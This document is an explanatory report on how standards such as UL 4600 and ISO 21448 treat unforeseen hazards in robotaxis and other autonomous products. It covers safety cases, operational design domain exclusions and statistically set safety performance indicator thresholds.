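# Unforeseen hazards and field feedback in the safety assurance of autonomous products

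## Unforeseen hazards, safety cases and maturity ratings

Autonomous products are machines that move and act without human supervision. The most familiar is the robotaxi, a car that carries paying passengers without a driver, but UL's *Intent and key principles* also lists mining and farm vehicles and lightweight drones. Safety assurance means finding out how such a product could hurt someone, reducing the danger, and giving other people good reason to accept the danger that remains.

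Much of the work of assuring a robotaxi's safety consists of listing the situations it will meet and the ways it could do harm in each, then checking the car against the list. But situations that nobody listed keep arising on public streets. An unforeseen hazard is a possible source of harm that nobody on the project had identified at the time of the assessment. Under UL 4600, the US safety standard for autonomous products, the developer writes a safety argument and keeps checking it against data from vehicles in service. Another approach is to grade the product, or part of it, before it goes into service. Can such a grade account for unforeseen hazards, or does that require an argument that the developer revises during operation?

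### Hazard, risk and operational design domain

The car industry has settled definitions for most of the terms involved, and those used here come from ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). An older series, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers vehicles that work as built but still behave dangerously, because their specification has a gap or their sensors and algorithms reach their limits. The standard's term for the absence of unreasonable risk from such gaps and limits is "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

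A hazard here is a potential source of harm caused by the vehicle's hazardous behaviour. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A risk is unreasonable if society judges it unacceptable in the given context, so engineering alone cannot set the threshold. A developer might use traffic statistics to derive a threshold, such as a maximum number of accidents per kilometre.

ISO illustrates the path from circumstance to harm with an emergency braking system on a motorway. The system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. Whatever in the surroundings led to the mistake is the triggering condition, and it activates an insufficiency, which here is the system's weak object recognition. People are hurt only if another condition is also present, such as a car following closely whose driver cannot react in time. The same triggering condition can therefore occur many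 times before anyone is injured.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the product is designed to operate. For a robotaxi, it might be the streets of one city, at up to 70 km/h, in any weather except snow and dense fog. Within the ODD, the robotaxi has to do all the driving and bring itself to a safe state when something goes wrong, since there is no driver to take over. The ODD limits what the developer must consider, but even a single city in fair weather contains more combinations of people, objects and behaviour than any team can list.

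### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Engineers distinguish known unknowns from unknown unknowns. A known unknown is a gap in knowledge that somebody has noticed. For example, the robotaxi team knows that heavy rain weakens pedestrian detection but has not yet measured by how much, so it can plan a test. Nobody can plan a test for an unknown unknown, because nobody has noticed the gap. Unforeseen hazards are unknown unknowns that can cause harm.

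The phrase "unknown unknowns" was in use in American aerospace and defence work by the late 1960s. In 1968 Hudson Drake, of the manufacturer North American Rockwell, counted "unanticipated unknowns" as well as known ones among the problems that a defence contractor must solve, and Lieutenant General William Bunker used the present terms, "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", when discussing complex weapons systems. Lighter (2011), in *unknown unknowns*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, quotes a 1969 Senate hearing on the defence budget, where the concern was that a contractor had to fix a production price with the "unknown unknowns" of engineering development still to come. By then the industry had shortened the term to "unk-unk". Lighter also found what looks like an example from 1950 in a social work journal, but could not confirm it.

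Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous on 12 February 2002. In the transcript of CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), a journalist mentions reports that there was no evidence of a direct link between Baghdad and terrorist organisations seeking weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied by distinguishing known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know". In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld recalls hearing a variant of the phrase in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when both sat on a commission on ballistic missiles. Its members objected to intelligence briefers who assumed that an activity was not happening because they had no information about it. A robotaxi company can make the same mistake if it assumes that a hazard does not exist because it never appeared in test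 drives.

Whether a hazard is unforeseen always depends on the team. In the exchange on the Dialect Society's list, David Barnhart remarked that what one group does not know, another may. This happens inside companies too. According to Aerospace America, the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, often no single engineering team has a complete mental model of how a complex system behaves. The people who train a robotaxi's perception software may not know about a hazard that is familiar to the staff who recover stranded cars or to the city's fire service.

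Whether a hazard is unforeseen also depends on the date. ISO notes that an insufficiency can be known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle". Once somebody on a team writes a hazard down, it is no longer unforeseen for that team, but a software update or a move to a second city can introduce hazards that did not exist at the last assessment. Any statement that a hazard was unforeseen should therefore specify who failed to foresee it and when. Unforeseen hazards are not necessarily unforeseeable. A team may miss one despite looking hard, or because it did not ask the right people.

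### The four scenario classes of ISO 21448

The unit of analysis in ISO 21448 is the scenario, a sequence of scenes on the road with the actions and events that connect them. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) explain in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* that every scenario falls into one of four classes, depending on whether it is known or unknown and whether it causes hazardous behaviour. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) interprets "known" as referring to prior knowledge about a scenario's occurrence in operation, and considers the approach original because it explicitly addresses scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe.

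For a robotaxi, the classes might contain the following invented cases.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low sun blinds the camera that reads traffic lights. The team has seen this in testing. | A pedestrian steps onto a marked crossing in daylight, and the car gives way. |
| Unknown | A lorry ahead carries a load of stop signs, and the car brakes hard on a fast road. Nobody on the team has thought of such a load. | Stilt-walkers fill the street. Nobody on the team has thought of them either, but the car stops and waits. |

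The examples in the lower row work only if the reader imagines a company where the idea has not come up, because no team can give an example of its own current unknowns.

For each known hazardous scenario, the developer evaluates the risk and changes the design until the probability of hazardous behaviour is acceptable. Developers cannot do this for scenarios nobody has described. According to Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, the standard expects developers to show by statistics-based testing that the risk from unknown scenarios is sufficiently low. Testing can also make unknown scenarios known. If a test vehicle encounters the lorry with the stop signs, that scenario becomes known and hazardous, and a successful redesign then makes it known and harmless.

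The standard's diagram of the four classes can mislead because, as Reichenbächer and colleagues stress, the size of each area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One common scenario that causes deaths can pose more risk than a thousand rare ones that cause minor damage, so halving the number of unknown hazardous scenarios does not necessarily halve the danger. Birkemeyer and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 provides no method or metric for determining the number of hazardous scenarios, and instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. They reviewed 159 articles on generating test scenarios and concluded that existing techniques did not produce scenarios that met the standard's requirements.

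The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on the operation phase. Reichenbächer and colleagues report that, before release, the developer must define a process for monitoring vehicles in the field, since previously unidentified hazards may force a new evaluation of the risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) nevertheless objects that the standard presumes developers can write specifications complete enough to reach acceptable risk before deployment. The two readings are compatible, because under ISO 21448 the argument for acceptable risk must hold on the day of release, and monitoring then helps keep it valid. The dispute is over how far the initial judgement can be relied on.

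### Safety cases and UL 4600

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Its claims are the statements the developer wants others to accept, its evidence consists of test results, analyses and records, and its argument explains why the evidence supports the claims. UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) gives a small example from a talk by Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, in which a vehicle avoids pedestrians by manoeuvring around those it has detected, and stops if it cannot.

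In a fuller version, the top claim would be that the robotaxi is acceptably safe in its ODD, and one of many claims beneath it would be that the car does not hit pedestrians. The argument would run through the two responses in Koopman's example, and the evidence would include measurements of braking distance and of how reliably the sensors pick out people. The argument is weak because it relies on the word "detected". If the software does not recognise a person crawling after a dropped phone as a pedestrian, the claim is false even though every braking measurement remains correct. An unforeseen hazard can defeat a safety case without contradicting any of its evidence, by violating an assumption that nobody thought to question. But because the argument is written down, engineers can trace which claim has failed and what else depends on it.

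UL 4600, the *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, centres the assessment on the safety case. Underwriters Laboratories, a US safety standards organisation, began the project with Koopman, who was then also at the company Edge Case Research. It introduced a draft in March 2019, and a panel of manufacturers, insurers, regulators, academics and others debated and voted on the text. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) announced the first edition on 1 April 2020. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) sets out a general framework, with light road vehicles as the concrete example.

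The second edition followed on 15 March 2022. UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* lists revisions to the requirements for safety cases, risk assessment, sensors and object tracking, among others. The third edition added self-driving lorries. UL Standards & Engagement announced it in March 2023 in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). There appears to be no fourth edition, since the American National Standards Institute's web shop still listed the 2023 edition as the most recent in June 2026.

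According to Underwriters Laboratories, UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk, and it prescribes no particular technology. UL Standards & Engagement explains that both the developer and an independent assessor check conformance. In its scope statement, the standard, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient and its lists of matters to consider as non-exhaustive, so the drafters did not think they had foreseen everything. Beyond these lists, the standard relies on feedback from operation, including safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to individual claims.

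### Maturity ratings and three ways to take account of the unforeseen

A maturity rating grades how far a model, component or product has been developed and checked, using fixed criteria. For example, a scheme for robotaxi perception software might award level 1 for a working prototype, level 3 once the developer has tested it on recorded drives from the whole ODD, and level 5 after an outside assessor has reviewed the results. The best-known scale is probably the technology readiness levels, which originated at NASA.

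Maturity ratings are attractive because they are brief. A city official choosing between two robotaxi operators can compare two grades in a minute, whereas two safety cases may take months to read and may not be comparable at all. But a grade alone leaves out the reasoning and assumptions behind it, and it describes the product as it was on the day of the assessment. Grades are comparable because they use fixed criteria, which somebody had to choose in advance.

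Whether a rating takes account of unforeseen hazards depends on what "takes account of" means. In the strictest sense, the assessor's report must name a particular hazard that the developer never thought of, such as the lorry with the stop signs. This is possible because an assessor who has seen other fleets may know of hazards that the developer's team does not. A rating meets this standard only if assessors find such hazards in time for the developer to act on them.

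A rating could instead estimate the risk from hazards not yet seen, without describing any of them. Insurers do something similar when they set a premium for a thousand houses without knowing which will burn. For a robotaxi, the estimate might be the expected number of injuries per million kilometres from causes missing from the hazard list. It would have to depend on data and on assumptions about how future streets resemble those already driven.

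Finally, a rating could record how well the developer can find and respond to unforeseen hazards. This would grade the organisation more than the car. It would cover whether the developer investigates odd events, how quickly it can restrict or stop the fleet, and whether a report from a street sweeper or a firefighter reaches an engineer who can change the software. A company could earn a high grade even if its car had many undiscovered hazards, provided that it discovers them early and corrects them before they do serious harm. The grade would also depend on what the company does after the rating, the period that a revised safety case covers.

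## What UL 4600 requires for hazards nobody has listed

UL 4600 deals with unforeseen hazards in two ways, neither of which requires anyone to predict a hazard that nobody has imagined. Before release, the developer must work through long lists of things other engineers have thought of. After release, the developer must collect data that could prove its safety case wrong.

### Clauses and prompt elements

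Chapters 5 to 17 form the core of the standard and set out what a safety case must contain. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that each chapter consists of numbered clauses, which are the requirements. Prompt elements beneath the clauses give more detail on what the safety case should address. Some prompt elements are mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Others are pitfalls, which warn of mistakes developers are prone to make.

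The prompts run to hundreds of pages. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* gives two examples from the first edition: lightning striking a moving vehicle, and black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, told the magazine that the lists cover all the "Did you think of that?" things. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), who presented UL 4600 to a US partnership on mine safety, called the lists "seeded hazard lists".

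A robotaxi team may never have considered tyre treads on the road. When its engineers reach the UL 4600 prompt about them, they have to ask whether their sensors can detect a strip of black rubber against new asphalt, and what the car would do if the sensors missed it. They may run a test, change the software or explain why the treads are harmless to their vehicle. In each case, the team now knows about a hazard it had not foreseen, because someone elsewhere had already met or imagined it. The developer has to consider every prompt but, as Koopman explained, need only do the work for those that matter to its product.

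The lists cannot do this for hazards that their writers also missed. In the third edition's scope statement, UL (2023) therefore expects design teams to add whatever is relevant to their own product and ODD. The first edition had extensive prompts only for light road vehicles, and UL stated that the drafters had not specifically tried to write extensive ones for other applications. A company building a driverless harvester could use many of the road prompts, but would have to work out for itself which hazards are peculiar to harvesting.

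The lists also change between editions. At its 2023 webinars, UL Standards & Engagement presented additions to the third edition about the aftermath of a crash, including vehicles left in unsafe positions and hazards from vehicle functions that activate or components that become energised. A developer who had worked through the second edition a year earlier would not have seen these additions. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in September 2021, anticipated a new version every year or two. Apparently no new edition has appeared since 2023, so developers learn about hazards that other fleets have discovered since then from other sources, if at all.

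UL 4600 largely leaves developers to decide how to search for hazards beyond the lists. The first edition required a hazard log, a running record of identified hazards, but accepted "any reasonable approach" to compiling the hazards in it. A team might hold workshops, analyse failures systematically or study crash reports. The qualification that the requirements are "possibly not sufficient" matters in practice because a developer can follow a reasonable method, consider every prompt and still miss a hazard without breaching the standard.

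The scope of UL 4600 nevertheless includes disorder on the road. One of UL's examples of what is in scope is a building fire where a crowd has spilled into the street, hoses lie across the road, burning debris is falling, the traffic signals have lost power, and injured people at the building's exits are summoning robotaxis to take them for treatment. A developer may write a safety case that depends on an orderly environment but must state that restriction expressly, because the standard does not assume order by default.

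### When the ODD excludes a hazard

The robotaxi does not have to provide full service at the fire. The developer has to argue that the risk is acceptable despite such scenes, and often the simplest way is to exclude the difficult condition from the ODD. UL 4600 requires a developer who does this to argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss any inconvenient hazard by declaring that the car was never designed for it.

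One of UL's two worked examples concerns snow. The company excludes snow from the ODD and keeps its cars in the depot when snow is forecast. But forecasts are sometimes wrong, and snow may start while a car is carrying passengers. The safety case must therefore still cover snow, and it needs two arguments. The first is that the car can end its trip by stopping in its lane despite the snow. The second, which needs evidence, is that snow is rare enough in the deployment area for the extra risk from these occasional stops to be acceptable.

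Some invented figures show how much depends on the second argument. Suppose unforecast snow falls on two days a year when 200 cars are out, and each car stops once in its lane each day. That makes 400 stops a year. If one stop in 10,000 leads to an injury, the company should expect one injury every 25 years. In a city with 20 such days a year, the same fleet would make 4,000 stops, and the company should expect an injury every two and a half years. An argument that was sound in the first city may therefore fail in the second, even though the cars and their software are identical.

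The calculation also has a gap if the company measured the injury rate on single cars stopping during test drives, because that rate leaves out what happens when 200 cars stop at once and an ambulance cannot get through. Having to justify an exclusion directs the team's attention to the right place, but the team may still miss something there.

In UL's other example, the ODD excludes unpaved roads without lane markings, and the company argues in its safety case that its maps and geofencing (virtual boundaries that the car will not cross) keep the vehicles off them. A crew then resurfaces a street mapped as an ordinary paved road, and for some days the street carries traffic but has no markings. The company must also argue in the safety case that it can identify such streets quickly.

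Here the map no longer matches the street. The developer can meet the duty only with a process that runs during operation, such as a feed of roadworks permits from the city, or a rule that the first car to find a street unmarked reports it and the rest avoid it. The example includes no figure for "quickly". If the crew starts at six in the morning and the map is updated at noon, the fleet could enter a street outside its ODD at any time in those six hours.

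Both examples start from a condition that somebody could name. A developer cannot exclude a lorry loaded with stop signs from an ODD without first thinking of one. For hazards nobody has thought of, the developer depends on the parts of UL 4600 that bring in field data.

### Where field data enter the safety case

Most of these provisions concern safety performance indicators (SPIs), which link a measurement and its threshold to a claim. Ratiu and colleagues trace them through the standard, and the main ones follow.

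| Clause | Subject | What the developer does with field data |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4.3 | Evidence on aspects of the product that are hard to reproduce | Uses SPIs to support the validity of the evidence (a prompt requires this) |
| 6.5.1 | Methods of reducing risk | Estimates the remaining risk from leading metrics, compares the estimate with lagging results and recalibrates (highly recommended) |
| 9.1.4 | Good practice in developing safety-related elements | Links SPI data to the exact configuration that produced them |
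| 14.6.2 | Risks from software updates | Considers, when analysing an update's effect on safety, whether the SPIs need updating too |
| 16.1.1 | Place of SPIs | Builds SPIs into the safety case |
| 16.2.1 to 16.2.5 | Definition of SPIs | Chooses and defines the indicators |
| 16.3.1 to 16.3.3 | Use of SPIs | Collects violations and other metric data, improves the product, and uses data from outside the SPIs to improve their predictive power |

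Clause 5.4.3 addresses a weakness in any safety case completed before release by using experience from operation to keep testing the evidence. Some of a robotaxi's behaviour, for example, is hard to reproduce on a test track, so evidence gathered there may not hold on the street.

The comparison under clause 6.5.1 could expose an unforeseen hazard that could not be found from any single number. For example, a company might use near misses to predict two minor collisions per million kilometres, and its fleet might then have six. The difference might be due to chance or a poor near-miss measure, but the cars may also be colliding with something in a way that nobody had considered and that produces no near misses beforehand. The company learns this only if it makes the comparison, which the standard highly recommends but does not make mandatory.

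Clauses 9.1.4 and 14.6.2 deal with a product that keeps changing. If half the fleet runs a new software version and hard braking becomes more common, engineers need to know which cars the data came from before they can find the cause. An update may also make an old indicator useless. Suppose the company counts how often its cars stop for double-parked vans, and a new version drives around them instead. The count will fall, but it will not measure any new danger from entering the oncoming lane.

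Of these provisions, clause 16.3.3 may matter most for hazards that nobody listed. An engineer who has not thought of a hazard will not have designed an indicator for it, so its first traces may well appear in other records, such as calls to the remote support desk. The clause concerns using such data to validate and improve the SPIs, but somebody still has to notice that an odd cluster of calls is relevant to safety.

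Ratiu and colleagues report that a note in chapter 16 of the standard also makes sole reliance on lagging indicators unacceptable. The developer must therefore measure conditions that may precede a crash, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, as well as crashes themselves. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains why crash counts are not enough. A traditional recall begins only after a clear trend in accidents has emerged, which with a new technology could mean after several fatal crashes. The paper argues that because so much about a self-driving car's safety is uncertain at release, the developer is obliged to monitor operations actively and respond to every incident, including near misses.

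This is a sensible rule, but somebody has to choose the leading indicators, and a team that chooses them by thinking through how known hazards develop will be better prepared for those hazards than for others. General measures, such as how often the car stops for no recorded reason, cover a wider range of hazards but are harder to interpret.

In presenting the standard, Fratrik and Nneji listed three things that field feedback should improve: the vehicle's design, the safety case and the evaluation of risk. A company that only patches the software after an odd event has improved the design, but its safety case may still rest on the assumption the event disproved, and other claims may depend on the same assumption. UL 4600 is voluntary, but monitoring is becoming a legal requirement. The UN rules for fully autonomous vehicles adopted on 24 June 2026 require continuous monitoring, according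 to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

### What an assessor can conclude from conformance

UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass/fail test of performance. Under the definition quoted in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, a product is safe if the risk remaining after mitigation is acceptable "as defined by the safety case". Whoever writes the safety case decides what "safe" means and has to argue that the product achieves it. One company could aim to match an average human driver and another to be ten times safer, and both could conform. UL places the question of what risk society should accept outside the standard's scope, along with other matters of law, policy and ethics.

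One prompt highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole product, so that a developer cannot justify many small risks by judging each one separately. This is useful, but the total includes only the listed hazards unless the developer adds an allowance for those it has not found.

The independent assessor who checks conformance alongside the developer may work for the same company if the relationship is at arm's length. In the first edition, the assessor mainly audited whether the safety case was complete and traceable. In the second, the assessor also examines technical substance, according to *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2*, a blog post on the new edition (Koopman, 2022). The assessor can therefore object that the team has overlooked a hazard, such as children on scooters, even if every claim in the safety case has evidence attached.

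An assessor who finds that a robotaxi conforms to UL 4600 can conclude that the developer has considered the prompts, logged its hazards, defended its exclusions, and put SPIs and a process for acting on them into the safety case. These findings show a good deal about how the company is prepared to discover hazards and respond to them. They do not include an estimate of the risk from undiscovered hazards, because the standard does not prescribe one. Which hazards an assessor adds to the list depends on that person's experience, so two competent assessors may add different ones.

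People outside learn even less. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions*, the assessment report states how far the developer has met the requirements but does not reveal what is in the safety case. There is no special certificate, and a company does not have to announce that it conforms. "The only people that know about it are the people in the room," Koopman told Mobility Engineering Tech. A city official who hears that two operators conform cannot tell from this which has better arrangements for finding hazards.

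Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, had previously worked on the US road safety regulator's five-star car safety ratings. He told the magazine that people are at first drawn to the idea of getting "some stamp", but that a safety case for an autonomous vehicle is an ongoing process. On this view, an assessor's approval applies to the safety case as it stood at the time, and the developer has to keep earning approval.

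### ISO 21448 and later ISO documents

ISO 21448 comes closer to requiring a judgement on unknown hazards before release. The developer first specifies acceptance criteria for the residual risk, the risk that remains after all countermeasures. Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios, and ISO lists two work products for it, the validation results for unknown hazardous scenarios and an evaluation of the residual risk. Clause 12 covers the overall judgement on whether the vehicle has achieved the safety of its intended functionality, and leads to a recommendation on release.

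A developer following this sequence has to assess scenarios that nobody has described and record that assessment before customers get the vehicle, not just promise to monitor the fleet. A maturity rating would have to do something similar to estimate the danger from unforeseen hazards. The obligation is less strict than it sounds because the ISO standard permits qualitative as well as quantitative criteria, including the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Like UL 4600, the standard leaves the developer to justify the level of risk it accepts.

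Clause 13 of ISO 21448 covers the period after release, with sections on what to observe in the field and how to evaluate and resolve the issues that come up. It uses monitoring to maintain a judgement about the vehicle's intended functionality. UL 4600 also includes field monitoring, but it ties each safety performance indicator (SPI) to a particular claim, so a violation shows engineers which part of the argument has failed.

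That judgement is also narrower. ISO 21448 excludes component faults, cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse of a vehicle's functions, and applies to road vehicles in series production. UL 4600 covers the vehicle and the infrastructure, services and support its safety depends on, through to maintenance and retirement. If a robotaxi switched on during a repair and injured a mechanic, the injury would fall within UL 4600 even if a failed chip was the cause. UL 4600 also allows a developer to use conformance with ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 as part of its safety case.

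ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision on 14 October 2025, so it may soon change. Two newer documents cover related subjects. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) addresses the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, such as a perception system that has learned from examples. Such a system is the component most likely to meet something absent from its training data. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of the whole automated driving system, which has to cope with the result. Both rank below a full International Standard, the first as a publicly available specification and the second as a technical specification.

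All these documents specify what a conforming developer must do, but judging whether those duties work requires evidence from vehicles and companies. Ratiu and colleagues, who set out the reasoning behind SPIs and then looked for ways to defeat it, warn that leading indicators may not give a team enough time to respond before someone is hurt, and that restricting the fleet may not prevent the loss. A developer could meet every clause of UL 4600 and still learn of a hazard from a crash. Measuring how often that happens would require knowing which hazards the indicators detected before a crash.

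## How safety performance indicators test a safety case

Safety performance indicators (SPIs) are measurements that could contradict a false claim that a developer might otherwise believe for years. UL 4600 describes them broadly, as performance metrics specifically related to safety. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, Koopman and Kane (2021) warn that teams may then apply the term to metrics that have little to do with safety. They propose a narrower definition, and the 2023 edition of the standard contains their wording.

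### Metric, evidence, threshold and claim

Under this definition, an SPI is a metric, supported by evidence, that the developer compares with a threshold to "condition" a claim in the safety case. The metric can describe the product, such as incidents per million kilometres, or the work behind it, such as maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs or defects per thousand lines of code. The evidence has to come from measurement. If engineers calculate from a data sheet that a sensor should miss one pedestrian in a million, that is a prediction, which an SPI could test.

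A metric means little for safety without a threshold. Koopman and Kane give the example of a camera that fails to detect 1% of objects. Whether that is good enough depends on the vehicle's other sensors and where it drives, and the developer has to decide this in the safety case. If the metric doesn't meet the threshold, that is an SPI violation.

A safety performance indicator (SPI) conditions a claim by supporting it while the result is true and falsifying it when the result is false. A metric that lacks a threshold or a claim is a key performance indicator (KPI). How smoothly a robotaxi takes corners is a KPI, because passengers care about it but it may have little bearing on crashes.

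PlusAI, a developer of self-driving lorries, publishes KPIs that seem more closely related to safety. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that in the first half of 2025 the company reached 86% "safety case readiness", drove 98% of its miles autonomously and completed 76% of trips without remote assistance. These figures help outsiders follow its progress towards a 2027 launch. But if one fell, an engineer could not tell from the figure which safety claim had failed, if any.

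An SPI also differs from an on-board safety monitor. The monitor acts within the vehicle, for example by stopping it when a sensor fails, while an SPI informs the people who maintain the safety case. One event can trigger both, but Koopman and Kane note that an individual vehicle can do nothing useful about many SPI violations, and that engineers can find some only by reviewing past data from the whole fleet.

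### Leading and lagging indicators

Lagging indicators count harm, and leading indicators measure what may precede it. *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) lists several leading indicators. Three of them appear below with invented claims and thresholds. Lidar is a laser scanner that measures distances.

| Claim | Metric | Threshold | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car does not injure pedestrians | Injuries to pedestrians | 1 per 100 million km | Lagging |
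| The car keeps its distance from pedestrians | Entries into a buffer zone around a pedestrian | 1 per 100,000 km | Leading |
| Camera and lidar rarely miss the same object | Objects that both miss | 1 per million objects | Leading |
| Technicians keep the sensors in working order | Sensor defects at inspection | 2 per 1,000 inspections | Leading |

The indicator for shared misses can help expose a cause that nobody has thought of. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss one object in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same object once in a million times. If the fleet's data show that this happens once in 10,000, the claim is wrong by a factor of 100, even though each sensor meets its own target. Sensors can share a weakness in practice. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which sets out the method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3 system, notes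 that radar and lidar algorithms both sometimes struggle to distinguish stationary objects from the background. A team that didn't know this could still find the excess of shared misses and then look for the reason.

TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, written for the planned British regulator of automated vehicles in use, recommends combining both types, as UL 4600 does.

### What a violated or satisfied SPI proves

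Ratiu and colleagues explain that a violated SPI means the claim is false, but the claim can also be false while its SPI is satisfied. For example, the company might test the claim that the car keeps its distance from pedestrians by using the car's own perception to count entries into the buffer zone. If the software overlooks the person crawling after a dropped phone, it puts no buffer zone there, so the car can pass 20 cm from the person's hand and the count will stay at zero. Collecting more data with the same measurement would not correct the error.

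A long period without violations is still some evidence. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) proposes a way to calculate how much. The method divides the opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. If *r* observations satisfy the SPI and *s* violate it, belief in the SPI is *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief is *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), and the rest is uncertainty. Ten observations without a violation give a belief of 0.83. With three violations among the ten, belief is 0.58 and disbelief 0.25. The method then merges this result with the existing opinion and subtracts an extra penalty for violations, so confidence grows slowly but falls as soon as a violation occurs.

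The method was tried in a driving simulator on software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In earlier tests the software had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones. During the simulated drives, an image counted as a violation if the software missed at least half the cones within range. When it missed several cones, probably because they were partly hidden, belief in the claim dropped immediately and took a long time to recover.

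The simulator supplied the true position of every cone, and no company has such a record of a public street. The calculation also depends on what the metric covers. In the case of the crawling person, every period without a violation would increase confidence in a false claim.

### A budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres

Many safety claims allow a small number of incidents. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident of a particular type per 100 million km. A single incident does not refute such a claim, because it may be the one the budget allows. Engineers have to look at the fleet's whole history to decide whether incidents are happening too often.

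The Poisson distribution gives the probabilities if incidents are independent and their rate is constant. When the expected number is *m*, the probability of exactly *k* incidents is e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!. A fleet that exactly meets the budget has an expected 0.1 incidents in the first 10 million km, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 0.10. An early incident is therefore unwelcome but compatible with the claim. In 200 million km the same fleet has an expected two incidents, and the probability of six or more is about 0.017, or 1 in 60. After six incidents the company could defend its claim only by attributing them to bad luck that rare.

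To set a threshold, the company decides how often it will tolerate a false alarm, which is a violation that occurs even though the claim is true. Suppose it chooses a limit of 5%. If the claim is true, the probability of five or more incidents in 200 million km is 5.3%, just over the limit, so the threshold is six. The table gives the thresholds for other distances, each treated as a single test.

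| Distance driven | Incidents expected at the budgeted rate | Violation at | Probability of a false alarm | Probability of a violation if the true rate is three times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million km | 0.1 | 2 | 0.5% | 4% |
| 50 million km | 0.5 | 3 | 1.4% | 19% |
| 100 million km | 1 | 4 | 1.9% | 35% |
| 200 million km | 2 | 6 | 1.7% | 55% |
| 500 million km | 5 | 10 | 3.2% | 93% |

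The last column shows the delay. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that each drive 100,000 km a year takes two years to cover 200 million km. If the cars cause three times as many incidents as the safety case allows, the chance of a violation by then is only 55%, and the company should expect six incidents instead of two. Waiting for 500 million km would make a violation much more likely, but would take five years.

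A lower threshold shortens the delay but produces more false alarms. With a threshold of four incidents in 200 million km, the probability of detecting the tripled rate rises to 85%, but the probability of a false alarm in a fleet within its budget also rises, to as much as 14%. Across 100 independent SPIs of this kind, the company should expect up to 14 false alarms every two years, compared with fewer than two at the higher threshold. Each one takes engineers away from other work, and a team that has investigated a dozen false alarms may be slower to act on a real one.

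These figures also qualify the statement that a violation falsifies the claim. When an indicator counts rare events, a violation only makes the claim improbable, but the company has agreed in advance to treat the claim as false.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, include the distance or number of operations in the indicator itself. In their example of an aircraft that taxis by itself, they convert a target of one sideways departure from the runway per million taxi operations directly into an indicator that allows at most one departure in a million operations. This indicator is easy to explain, but an aircraft that exactly meets the target would still have two or more departures in about 26% of periods of a million operations. A developer who copies a target into a threshold this way accepts a high false alarm rate, perhaps without noticing.

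The same paper uses illustrative numbers to show how risk can rise without any incident. One safeguard switches off the aircraft's perception software when it can no longer follow the centre line. It worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. Airport staff later let the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts, so that planes clear the runway sooner, and it then fails in four of ten operations. Combining the old and new results gives an estimated success rate of 71%. With updated figures for how often the runway markings are hard to see, the estimated probability of leaving the runway rises by about half. If staff also delay the emergency braking, it rises to about 15 times the original value. No aircraft has yet left the runway, so counting those incidents would not reveal the added risk, but counting safeguard failures would have given a warning.

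Leading indicators also give results sooner because the events they count are more common. If the budget for entries into pedestrian buffer zones is one per 100,000 km, the fleet of 1,000 robotaxis can run the equivalent of the 200-million-kilometre test in less than a day. The result for buffer-zone entries is informative about injuries only if the two rates rise and fall together, which the company has to check against its lagging data.

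### Deriving indicators from the safety argument

In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) derive monitoring requirements from the safety case. Before deployment, engineers go through each claim and piece of evidence and ask what could happen in operation that would defeat it. They write down each answer as a challenge, together with the observation that would support that challenge. They then specify what to monitor, how to judge the data, and what value triggers a response. A team that instead measures whatever its vehicles already record may leave important claims untested.

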